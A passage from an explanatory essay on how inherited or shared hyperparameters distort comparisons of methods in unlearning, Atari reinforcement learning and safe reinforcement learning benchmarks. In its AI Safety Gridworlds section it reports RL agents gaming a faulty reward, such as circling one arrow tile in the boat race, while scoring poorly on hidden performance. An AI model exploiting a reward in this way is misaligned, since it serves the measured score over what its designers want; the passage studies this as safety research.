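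The separate searches did not remove every shortfall either. In 12 of the 16 learning-rate searches, the chosen value was the lowest or highest tested, so a better one may lie outside the range. KL Min on Qwen is the clearest example. It barely changed the model and came seventh, but the search stopped at 0.00002. On LLaVA, it did nothing at 0.00001 and worked well at 0.00005, a rate the team never tried for it on Qwen. Its fall from third to seventh may therefore be due to the limited search range, and I would not read it as evidence that KL Min fails on newer models.

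### Benchmarks that tune each method

Text-only unlearning also has a tradition of shared configurations, which Chew and colleagues trace to TOFU, a 2024 benchmark built on facts about 200 fictitious authors. Three of TOFU's authors later worked on OpenUnlearning, in which Dorna and colleagues tuned each method separately. They allotted 27 trials to each of eight methods on the TOFU task "to ensure fairness", but the grids they list contain 20 to 27 configurations, so the budgets were close to equal.

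The team tuned each method over its own grid of settings. They varied the learning rate, steering strength and network layer for RMU, and the learning rate, β and retain-set weight for NPO. For each method, they kept the configuration that best balanced forgetting and general usefulness. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first with an overall score of 0.53, and RMU came second with 0.52. GradDiff, the same method as GADiff, came last, though it comes first if the final score leaves out privacy.

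Researchers who give every method an equal budget must still choose the search space. For most methods, including their version of IDK, Dorna and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. That version removed very little knowledge, with a forgetting score of 0.08 out of 1. The method may be weak on this task, or its best learning rate may be above that range, as the results on Qwen might suggest. Those results come from a study that used a different model and way of training, so the comparison is only a hint.

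In the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, 1,121 teams competed to make an age-guessing model forget the faces of certain users. Entrants could improve their methods using their scores on a public leaderboard, whereas researchers had developed the existing methods without seeing the competition's metric. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) compared seven of the top entries with methods from the literature. Running the older methods with their published settings would have strongly favoured the competition entries.

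The team therefore tuned the older methods "optimistically". They tried several configurations of each, mostly three values for each of three hyperparameters, and kept whichever got the highest final score on the competition's own metric. They ran every configuration ten times to reduce the effect of luck. Choosing a configuration by its final score normally flatters a method, but the entrants had already benefited from this. Triantafillou and colleagues explained that less generous tuning might have led them to wrongly conclude that the new methods were better.

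Several entries still beat all the older methods, which is much stronger evidence of progress than a win over defaults. The comparison isn't completely even, because picking the best of more than a thousand teams is a far larger search than trying 27 configurations. However, a new split of the data into forget and retain sets limited how much the entrants could gain from luck.

A second test, on handwritten characters, showed that the same number of trials can help methods unequally. The team tried 27 configurations of each of several methods, centred on the values that had worked for faces. None of the 27 worked well for Fanchuan, one of the top entries. Random Label, an older method that trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, did better than some of the top entries. The team warned that extensive tuning might change the ranking. They presented the test as a measure of how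 easily people can reuse a method.

### When sharing is reasonable

Giving every method the same configuration saves compute. The grids in Chew and colleagues' search total 42 configurations per model, compared with nine for a benchmark that runs every method once. For very large models, that difference may be enough to justify a shared configuration. Saving compute is a weaker excuse for small models. Dorna and colleagues say an experiment on their one-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes, so 27 trials for each of eight methods would take a little over two days on one graphics processor.

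Sharing a configuration also stops authors from giving their own method extra tuning, which is useful because papers rarely describe how they tuned the baselines. But someone still has to choose the shared values. If they come from the paper that introduced one of the methods, that method has an advantage that readers can't see in the results table.

The best reason to share a configuration is to isolate one component. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MINT, a reinforcement learning method for tasks in which some actions have lasting effects. In one test, a simulated diabetes patient can receive fast-acting or long-acting insulin. MINT decides separately whether to act, which insulin to use and how much to give. The main baseline receives the same information but sets both doses at once with a single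 policy. Both methods use two layers of 256 units, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a batch size of 256, so the only intended difference is how they make decisions. MINT kept the patient's blood sugar in the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the baseline.

If the team had given the two methods different learning rates, a reader could not have told how much of the gap came from the new component. Tuning each method separately shows which complete method works better when set up well. Both questions are legitimate, but researchers often use the same configuration for every method and then claim to have shown which one works better when set up well.

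Isolating a component this way works if adding it leaves the best hyperparameter values roughly unchanged. That seems to hold for TRADES, whose lead over plain adversarial training hardly changed with the shared weight decay, but not for QR-DQN and DQN, which responded differently to smaller batches because of a single component. Two methods that differ by only one component may therefore perform best at different hyperparameter values. Running both at a few neighbouring values takes little compute and can show whether they do.

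MINT and its baseline are also less closely matched than their shared settings suggest. MINT has an extra hyperparameter that controls how randomly it chooses between kinds of action, and the team used a different value in each of three benchmarks. In the diabetes task, MINT's networks have about 373,000 parameters, compared with 225,000 for the baseline. Neither difference obviously explains a 26-point gap, but either could matter if the gap were small.

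Equal treatment clearly fails in one of the same study's comparisons, where every method trained for 200,000 steps. PPO learns only from fresh experience, so it updated its policy 100 times, while methods that reuse stored experience made about 195,000 updates. PPO and two constrained methods that learn in a similar way kept blood sugar in range 11% to 13% of the time, while all the others did so at least 64% of the time. Mguni and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as evidence that constrained reinforcement learning can't control blood sugar.

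Using the same settings for every method is easier to justify when those settings belong to the test rather than to the methods. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi et al., 2025) is a benchmark for methods that stop image generators from producing unsafe pictures. After a safety method has been applied, the benchmark trains the model further on harmless images, as a customer might, and checks whether unsafe pictures return. It uses one set of values for this extra training, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 16, "to ensure fairness and reproducibility". This argument is sound because the extra training is a stress test, and choosing a gentler version for each method would defeat its purpose.

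The severity of the test can still affect the ranking. Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate of the extra training from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and several representative methods kept the same order. They describe their chosen rate as mid-range, but it is the highest in their list of settings, so the check seems to cover only gentler training. Changing the type of training did alter the order. When the extra training adjusted the whole image-generating network, the safety method UCE scored 0.942 for robustness and ESD scored 0.684. With a lighter technique that trains a small add-on, ESD scored 0.950 and UCE 0.819. A developer who expects customers to use the lighter technique would have good reason to prefer ESD, even though UCE scores higher on the harsher test.

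## What breaks when a configuration is carried into a new setting

A baseline that its inventors tuned thoroughly and reported honestly can still be badly tuned for a new environment, training length or network size, because the best values of many hyperparameters depend on these things. A new method being compared with the baseline usually avoids this problem, because its inventors tune it in the setting where they test it.

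### What each value assumes

The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead an agent considers consequences. A common rule of thumb is that it looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives 100 steps for 0.99, 33 for 0.97 and 10 for 0.9. A higher factor also makes learning harder, because the agent has to estimate a longer sum of uncertain rewards.

How many updates an agent should make per step of play depends on how scarce experience is. DQN and Rainbow store and reuse experience, and by default they update the network once every four steps. This gives about 12.5 million updates over 50 million steps, but at most 25,000 in a run of 100,000 steps. With its published settings, Rainbow also starts learning only after 20,000 steps, which is 0.04% of the long run but a fifth of the short one.

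Exploration schedules depend on how long training lasts. Many agents start by acting at random and gradually rely more on what they have learned. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained the Rainbow agent for a million steps in small test environments. In most environments, they lowered its share of random actions from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. With the same schedule in a 100,000-step training run, the agent would still act at random 89% of the time at the end.

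Reward clipping assumes that the size of a reward doesn't matter beyond a fixed limit. Atari agents usually clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. In one of the gridworlds, the agent loses 1 point for every step and another 30 for stepping on a forbidden tile if a supervisor is present. Clipping would reduce that combined penalty to 1 point, the same as for any other step, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the tile. Leike and colleagues instead divided A2C's rewards by the largest one available in each environment, which keeps them in proportion.

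Rescaling the task reward also changes the strength of a safety penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue an unrelated goal. The agent maximizes the task reward minus λ times the size of that change. Dividing the task reward by five without changing the penalty has the same effect as multiplying λ by five, apart from the overall scale. When Turner and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

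The width and depth of a network should depend on how complicated the task is and how much experience is available for training. They also affect which values of other hyperparameters work well. For instance, PPO probably collapsed on Hopper with a larger network because the learning rate was no longer suitable.

### Rainbow and SimPLe on two hours of play

The comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow shows how much these values can matter. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to learn games about as quickly as people do, so they allowed 102,400 steps in each of 26 games, or roughly two hours of play. SimPLe trains a network to predict the next image and reward, then uses PPO to train an agent for 15.2 million steps inside this learned simulator. On more than half the games, Rainbow, which has no simulator, needed at least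 twice as many real steps to match SimPLe's score. On Freeway, it needed more than ten times as many.

Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow themselves rather than simply copying its published values, because researchers rarely tested agents on so little data. They searched over five hyperparameters and trained five agents with each configuration. But they ran the search on a single game, Pong, and trained each agent for a million steps, ten times as long as in the comparison. Pong was probably a poor guide at that length, because a configuration that learned slowly at first could still do very well in the search. With the chosen values, Rainbow scored −19.5 after 100,000 steps, hardly better than random play, but 20.6 after a million, close to the maximum of 21.

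For the three hyperparameters below, the search produced the same values used in the published agent. Two later attempts to tune Rainbow for the short test produced different values.

| | Published Rainbow | Kaiser and colleagues | Van Hasselt and colleagues | Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training length the values were chosen for | 50 million steps | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates per step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |
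| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Reward steps used in each update | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3 |

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides gave a theoretical reason to find SimPLe's win surprising. A perfect simulator started from situations the agent has already met would produce exactly what the agent's stored experience already contains, so an imperfect one should not teach the agent more.

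They then retuned Rainbow, mainly by changing the three values in the table, which raised the number of updates possible in a 100,000-step run from about 20,000 to about 98,000. They also used a higher learning rate and a smaller network, with 256 hidden units instead of 512. Although they did not search exhaustively, Rainbow's median score, measured relative to human and random play, matched SimPLe's after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher after 100,000.

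In further tests, going back to one update every four steps hurt Rainbow more than shortening the reward sequence from 20 steps to 5. Quadrupling the batch size instead of the number of updates gave the agent just as many stored experiences to learn from, but its score was significantly lower, so the number of updates mattered in itself.

Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that the retuned Rainbow beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, although their own list of scores shows 16. They used the first version of SimPLe's results. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe's scores by training the simulator five times longer, and with those scores each method wins 13 games. Extra effort had improved both methods, and Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge the tie in the later version of the SimPLe paper.

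Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, ran Rainbow with eight updates per step and a shorter exploration schedule. This version also split the 26 games 13 to 13 with SimPLe, and its median score relative to human play was more than 10 percentage points higher. It outscored Kaiser and colleagues' tuned Rainbow in all 26 games. It finished training within a day on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

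Kielak found a similar but weaker pattern for Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to start. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games after 2.5 million steps, but won only 14 against a DQN that updated at every step.

SimPLe's overall lead came from the baseline's configuration, since the retuned Rainbow agents show that Rainbow can do about as well overall without a simulator. But neither study ran SimPLe with fewer updates to see how much its scores would fall, so Kielak's conclusion that its advantage came from extra updates and not from the simulator goes further than the evidence. On Freeway, originally SimPLe's best case, Rainbow rose from 0.1 to 27.9 with van Hasselt and colleagues' values and to 25 with Kielak's, while SimPLe scored 16.7. In some games, though, SimPLe kept a large advantage. On Crazy Climber, it scored about 62,600, while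 the two retuned agents scored about 16,200 and 21,300.

### Do good values stay good?

A single case can't show how common this problem is. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it with about 108,000 training runs, varying 12 hyperparameters on 26 Atari games with five seeds each. They used two agents designed for the short test, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. They ran each agent at two training lengths, 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) and 40 million frames, which is a hundred times as long.

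Several values that were good in the short test were poor in the long one, and the reverse.

| Hyperparameter | 100,000 steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 1 is best, 6 is poor | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Reward steps used in each update | About 10 is best | Fewer are better, as low as 1 for DER |
| Width of the image-processing layers | A quarter of the standard width is worst | A quarter of the standard width is best |
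| Layer normalization (rescaling signals inside the network) in the final layers | Worse than none | Best option tested |
| Adam's epsilon | Below 0.00015 | 0.015 |

The first row helps explain the SimPLe episode. Kaiser and colleagues tried one update per step, but it performed worse than one update every four steps when trained for a million steps on Pong. The last row is more surprising because few researchers would think of retuning epsilon, a small constant that mainly prevents division by zero in the Adam optimizer.

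The best values also differed between games, even with the same agent and training length. In the long runs, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst on nearly every other game. A discount factor of 0.99 was best for DER on 12 games but worst on Private Eye. On Gopher, an extreme case, reducing the number of reward steps from 10 to 1 multiplied DER's score by about 28, and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplied it by 4.5. Researchers often tune on three to five games before testing on the full set, so their results may depend heavily on which games they tuned on.

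Hyperparameter values transferred better between the two agents than between games. To compare the three kinds of transfer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ranked the values of each hyperparameter in every setting. For each value, they subtracted the lowest rank from the highest and divided by the number of values minus one, then averaged the results across values. A score of 0 means the ranking never changed. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to 0.67. Every score between the two agents was below 0.5, and scores were highest between games.

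These scores exaggerate the contrast. With five values, even a complete reversal between two agents scores only 0.6, whereas the score across 26 games can reach 1, because each value can be best in one game and worst in another. A score just under 0.5 between two agents therefore reflects more disagreement than it seems to. DER and DrQ(ε) are also closely related agents that received the same number of updates, so the result gives some support to borrowing values from a similar agent in the same setting but provides little evidence about borrowing them from a very different agent.

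### Retuning for every network width

Changing the size of a network raises the same problem in unlearning. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) compares five unlearning methods on image classifiers of different widths. The methods' inventors had tuned the hyperparameters at the networks' standard widths. If Alon and Dar had kept those hyperparameters and a method had failed on a narrow network, nobody could have told whether the network's width or the poorly suited hyperparameters caused the failure.

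They therefore searched for new values for each method at each width, separately for each dataset and unlearning goal. One goal was privacy, meaning that an attacker can't tell which examples the model has forgotten. The other was bias removal, meaning that the model stops giving the labels it learned from bad examples. Each search weighed success at the goal against lost accuracy on other images. The searches took so much compute that the team ran each experiment with only three seeds.

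After retuning, unlearning usually worked best on networks wide enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. These networks could change their answers near the forgotten examples while leaving most other answers alone. Alon and Dar retuned each method at each width, so this finding is much more likely to reflect the width itself than mismatched hyperparameters. They warn that unsuitable values can severely harm a method, but they give this as a reason for retuning and don't measure how much worse the methods would have done with the old values.

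### AI Safety Gridworlds

Test environments built for safety research often come with results for standard agents, which later researchers may use as baselines. How the agents were configured affects what a reader can conclude from those results. Leike and colleagues designed eight kinds of safety problem on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In some, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want.

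The team trained Rainbow and A2C, an agent that learns its policy from fresh experience, for a million steps each. Both agents used two layers of 100 units and a discount factor of 0.99, which seems reasonable because an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The team ran 20 seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs. They report that getting the agents to maximize even the visible reward took quite a bit of tuning, and they did not simply carry over an Atari configuration.

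In four environments, both agents earned high rewards but had low performance scores. In the boat race, for example, an agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the track. The reward itself favours the wrong behaviour, and a better-tuned agent would exploit it more reliably, so poor tuning can't explain this failure. Leike and colleagues make the same point and add that neither agent was designed for such problems. The results are good evidence that maximizing a faulty reward leads to bad behaviour, but they don't show whether Rainbow or A2C is safer.

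Tuning matters more where the reward and the performance score are the same. In one environment, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking it makes 90% of its later actions random. Rainbow drank the whisky when Leike and colleagues set its updates to use one reward step, which they did to test a purely *off-policy* agent, one that learns about the best possible behaviour rather than its own. With three reward steps, the published value, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The test therefore supports a conclusion about one-step off-policy learning, but not about Rainbow as published.

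The exploration schedule also affected the result in a room where an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random action sent it left or right, which made it hard to predict. This worked reasonably well at first but poorly once random actions had fallen to about 1%. A shorter experiment or a slower schedule would have made Rainbow look better at handling an opponent.

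The team also removed the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation, because A2C's training occasionally collapsed. The remaining averages therefore describe agents whose training went fairly well. Measuring how often training produces a dangerous agent would require the removed runs too.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test of side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points by creating or removing patterns of cells. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which carry no reward.

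Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and chose a discount factor of 0.97 after trying various hyperparameters. They found that performance was sensitive to the discount factor, especially early in training. An agent loses the points it earned for building a pattern if the pattern later breaks. With a high discount factor, expected gains and losses tend to cancel out, so the agent has little reason to explore. With a low one, the agent often guards what it has built so closely that it gets stuck.

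These reasons concern how well the agent learns its task. Wainwright and Eckersley do not link the discount factor to side effects, so we cannot tell from their work whether 0.97 made their agents look more or less safe than another value, such as 0.99, would have.

The evidence that general competence matters is stronger. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, then leveled off while the agents kept getting better at the task. Some of the damage came from mistakes by agents that were not fully optimized. A badly configured baseline agent might therefore cause extra side effects through incompetence, which would make a new safety method look better than it is. But most of the damage remained even when the agents were well trained, and Wainwright and Eckersley attribute it mainly to a reward that gives agents no reason to protect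 green cells.

Turner and colleagues later tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They tuned every agent's hyperparameters on one task and reused them on the other three. The table compares AUP with ordinary PPO, which has no side-effect penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version (used for tuning) | 28% | Higher |
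| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns where new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP did best on the task used for tuning. Some of its values may have suited that task in particular, or the other tasks may be harder, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. AUP's results also vary on the tuning task. In a separate set of runs on that task with the default values, it had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. With that much variation, the weaker results on the other tasks are not good evidence that the tuned values work less well there.

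The design does test how well AUP works without retuning, which matters in practice. AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and also earned more reward on the one with random growth. A simpler method that penalizes any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks, but usually earned no reward on the task with random growth. Showing how much either method could improve would require tuning it separately for each task.

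## A worked case: constrained reinforcement learning

In June 2026, a team from Eindhoven University of Technology published a benchmark for safe robot control, along with tests of how its results depend on inherited hyperparameters. On one task, a method called FOCOPS earned about twice as much reward as the older PPO-Lagrangian, with both at the same safety limit. Changing one inherited hyperparameter put PPO-Lagrangian well ahead. Readers can work out from the published scores how much of the original gap came from that hyperparameter.

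### Reward under a cost bound

Many safe reinforcement learning methods keep two scores. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and a separate *cost* measures unsafe behaviour. The vase-avoiding robot might earn 1 for reaching the charger and incur a cost of 1 for each vase it knocks over. Its designers then choose a *cost bound*, d, the amount of cost per episode that they will accept. With d = 0.1, the robot may break one vase in every ten episodes on average. The agent faces a constrained problem:

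maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over episodes. With a bound, the designers only have to state how much damage is acceptable. If they subtracted the cost from the reward instead, they would have to decide in advance how many broken vases a trip to the charger is worth.

Because the bound applies to an average, single episodes can go far above it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) argues that this often makes the approach unsuitable where safety is critical.

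### PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and goes over it several times, making actions that turned out well more likely. If the policy changes too much, the batch no longer shows how the agent now behaves, and performance can collapse. PPO discourages this with a *clip value*, ε. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A, the advantage, be how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. For each action in the batch, PPO tries to increase

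min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

where clip(ρ) is ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose an action with a probability of 0.20 turned out well. With a clip value of 0.3, PPO gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.26. With a clip value of 0.1, the incentive ends at 0.22.

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, λ, which sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. PPO then maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier changes as training goes on:

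λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the average cost in recent episodes and α is the multiplier's own learning rate. λ rises while C exceeds the bound, which makes cost count for more, and falls while C is below it, which lets the agent take more risks for reward.

FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space) also has a multiplier for cost, but it limits policy changes differently. It computes the best next policy within the cost bound and a limit on how far the policy may move, then trains the network to approximate it. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the new policy close to the old one. FOCOPS has no clip value, so a badly chosen one can't worsen its results.

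### The benchmark and its defaults

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, with ten seeds per method. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. In each of the 24 combinations of task and level, the safe policy with the highest reward won.

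P3O, which raises a penalty on cost whenever the agent exceeds the bound, won eight times. FOCOPS won six times. PPO-Lagrangian won only twice, although it was safe in 96% of the combinations, more than any other method. Tomilin and colleagues named P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods on the benchmark.

The network design and basic PPO values came from Brax, a simulation library. Tomilin and colleagues describe these defaults as tuned for unconstrained locomotion, where robots learn to move without a cost constraint. The PPO clip value was 0.3.

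The main comparison almost certainly used these defaults. Tomilin and colleagues say that all their experiments did unless noted otherwise, and they note no exception for this one. The scores are also consistent with the defaults. On the easiest level of Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian scored 26.6 in the main comparison, which is close to its score with a clip value of 0.3 in later tests and far from its score with 0.1.

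### Changing the clip value

In Point Push, a small round robot pushes a block into a goal area while staying out of hazard zones. Tomilin and colleagues tested other values of the basic hyperparameters on the easiest level of this task and two others. They changed one value at a time and trained for 300 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the average reward, with the cost in brackets.

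| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 (default) | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.2 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS, default values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) | 50.3 (24.2) |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 (25.6) | 70.4 (23.3) | 108.7 (24.3) | 112.9 (24.3) |
| Point Goal | 33.9 (23.8) | 36.2 (24.9) | 37.2 (24.9) | 36.8 (24.8) |

On Point Push, FOCOPS leads by 25.0 when both methods use the defaults. A clip value of 0.1 more than triples PPO-Lagrangian's reward and puts it 30.9 ahead, still within the bound. PPO-Lagrangian's tuning shortfall at the default is therefore at least 81.2 − 25.3 = 55.9. No other FOCOPS configuration in these runs earned more than 50.3 within the bound, so its estimated shortfall is zero. Splitting the observed lead into a true difference and two shortfalls, as in the first section, gives

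FOCOPS's lead = (50.3 − 81.2) + 55.9 − 0 = −30.9 + 55.9 = 25.0

On these figures, FOCOPS is the weaker method by 30.9 points and appears to win only because the default suits PPO-Lagrangian so badly.

Tuning also improves FOCOPS. In a second set of runs, Tomilin and colleagues varied the hyperparameters specific to each safety method. Lowering the weight on FOCOPS's KL penalty from 1.5 to 0.5, which lets the policy change more, raised its reward on Point Push to 71.2. If 71.2 is the best FOCOPS can do, its shortfall is 20.9, it trails PPO-Lagrangian by only 10.0, and the sum becomes −10.0 + 55.9 − 20.9 = 25.0. These runs lasted 500 million steps, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 81.2 in 300 million, so the comparison probably favours FOCOPS.

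Over both sets of runs, each method happened to get 13 configurations, so the comparison is reasonably even. A difference of 10 points over three seeds is too small to show that PPO-Lagrangian is better, but FOCOPS no longer appears to have a two-to-one advantage.

Point Push matters to the overall ranking because its three levels account for three of FOCOPS's six wins. PPO-Lagrangian with the lower clip value would probably have won the easiest level. Nobody has published the same test for the two harder levels, where FOCOPS won by about 30 points or more.

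The default may also have distorted how much reward agents appeared to give up for safety. Tomilin and colleagues included ordinary PPO as a rough guide to how much reward an agent can earn if it ignores the safety constraint. It earned 64.5 on this task, against 64.3 for FOCOPS in the main comparison, which made 64.5 look like about the most any agent could earn. Yet PPO-Lagrangian earned 81.2 within the bound once it had a better clip value, so ordinary PPO had presumably run with an unsuitable value too.

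### A shared value that reverses the order

The clip value affects only one of the two methods, so one might see this as a special case. But the *entropy coefficient* affects both. It sets the size of a bonus for keeping actions varied, which encourages exploration. These are the rewards on Point Push with the clip value left at 0.3:

| Shared entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | Result |
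|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 53.5 | FOCOPS ahead by 48.8 |
| 0.005 (default) | 25.3 | 50.3 | FOCOPS ahead by 25.0 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 29.3 | PPO-Lagrangian ahead by 40.8 |

A paper could use any of these three values for every method and describe the comparison as fair. (With a coefficient of 0, FOCOPS's cost was 26.4, slightly over the bound.)

Good values for PPO-Lagrangian would have been hard to predict without a search. Lowering the clip value helped, which suggests that the policy was changing too much at each update. But doubling the learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, also helped, raising the reward from 25.3 to 51.4.

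### The other two tasks

In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target without passing over hazards. Lowering the clip value to 0.1 reduced FOCOPS's lead over PPO-Lagrangian from 74.9 to 4.2. Raising the entropy coefficient to 0.02 instead brought PPO-Lagrangian to 117.3, about the same as FOCOPS's best result in that set of runs, 116.8.

This result is less reliable than the one on Point Push, because scores on Reacher Reach varied a lot between runs with the same configuration. With the defaults and 500 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 56.8 over three seeds but 100.2 over the ten seeds of the main comparison. Part of the apparent gain from a lower clip value may therefore be due to luck or the difference in training length. FOCOPS averaged 149.4 over ten seeds, and it's unclear whether PPO-Lagrangian could match that.

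On Point Goal, where the robot moves between goals and avoids hazards, the results changed little, from a 2.9-point lead for FOCOPS to a 0.4-point lead for PPO-Lagrangian. The same default therefore lowered PPO-Lagrangian's score by about 3 points on Point Goal and 56 on another task. Anyone who checked the clip value only on Point Goal would have found it acceptable.

### Why the cost gave no warning

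On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 across the 11 configurations in the first set of runs, while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. The multiplier probably explains why the cost varied so little, since it keeps adjusting until the cost is close to the bound, however well the agent has learned the task. Researchers who check only that a baseline meets the bound would conclude that it is working properly, even when it earns a fraction of the reward it could.

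Two other methods that adjust a cost multiplier, PPO-PID (a variant of PPO-Lagrangian with a more responsive multiplier) and FOCOPS, also mostly stayed near the bound on Point Push and Point Goal. Across all three methods on these two tasks, only one configuration exceeded the bound by more than 1.5. Control was looser on Reacher Reach, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 32.0 without the entropy bonus and P3O's reached 49.8 with a low learning rate.

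PPOSauté was the clear exception. It shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains and penalizes it for going over, rather than adjusting a multiplier. A separate discount factor for the budget strongly affects how cautiously the agent behaves.

| Budget discount | Point Goal: reward (cost) | Point Push: reward (cost) | Reacher Reach: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 (99.8) | 54.7 (84.5) | 194.4 (102.2) |
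| 0.99 (default) | 34.6 (93.6) | 16.6 (48.4) | 24.8 (12.1) |
| 0.999 | −0.6 (0.2) | −5.1 (4.0) | 34.4 (11.4) |

In the main comparison, PPOSauté was safe in only 25% of the combinations of task and level. That figure partly reflects the default discount factor for costs, 0.99, which simply matches the one for rewards. With 0.999, the agent was safe on all three tasks here but earned almost no reward on two of them. A value in between might balance safety and reward better, but Tomilin and colleagues did not test one.

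### How much three seeds can show

Tomilin and colleagues also measured the effect of seed count by training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% above and below the average score with three seeds, and about 22% with five. Three-seed results can look more certain than they are on Point Push and Reacher Reach, where the first three runs happened to agree, making the interval narrower than with 20 seeds.

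Applying the 40% figure to Point Push gives rough reward ranges. PPO-Lagrangian's reward would lie between 15 and 35 with a clip value of 0.3, and between 49 and 114 with 0.1. These ranges do not overlap, so the improvement from the lower clip value is very likely real. FOCOPS's range at its defaults, 30 to 70, overlaps with PPO-Lagrangian's range at 0.1, so the reversal is less certain.

Two related methods also improved with the clip value at 0.1, which makes luck an even less likely explanation. On Point Push, PPO-PID went from 31.4 to 81.4 and P3O from 34.0 to 82.1. The three methods were up to 9 points apart at the default but within a point of each other at 0.1, so some of their original ranking may also have come from the default.

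The search covered only three of the eight tasks, all at the easiest level, and most of its runs were shorter than those in the main comparison. The best clip value was the lowest one tested, so an even lower one might work better. The team changed one value at a time, so they did not test PPO-Lagrangian with both a lower clip value and a higher entropy coefficient.

A check like this can be quick. PPO ran at about 621,000 steps per second on Reacher Reach with one graphics processor. At that speed, testing two more clip values on one task with three seeds and 300 million steps takes less than an hour. On Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, the same six runs would take about a day at 20,000 steps per second, the highest speed Tomilin and colleagues reached.

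### How recent papers treat their baselines

Some recent papers still run their baselines with library defaults or standard values. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from recorded data. Its method trains a policy that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, then cautiously searches for good targets in the environment. It was the only method of seven to stay within the cost bound on all nine tasks. Most of the baselines used the default hyperparameters of the OSRL library.

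One baseline, BCQ-Lag, exceeded the bound on eight of the nine tasks, once by a factor of 27. The same three values controlled its multiplier on every task, and they may have been unsuitable. But learning from fixed records is also harder, because the agent can't try out its current policy and observe the cost. Without a search over those values, we can't separate the two explanations.

The comparison with another baseline, CDT, is better controlled. Wachi and colleagues' method uses CDT's network and training values and differs only in how it chooses the targets, so the comparison isolates the benefit of searching for them. CDT's targets were the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the bound, and it exceeded the bound on two tasks. However, the search is itself a kind of tuning in the test environment, and the baselines had no equivalent.

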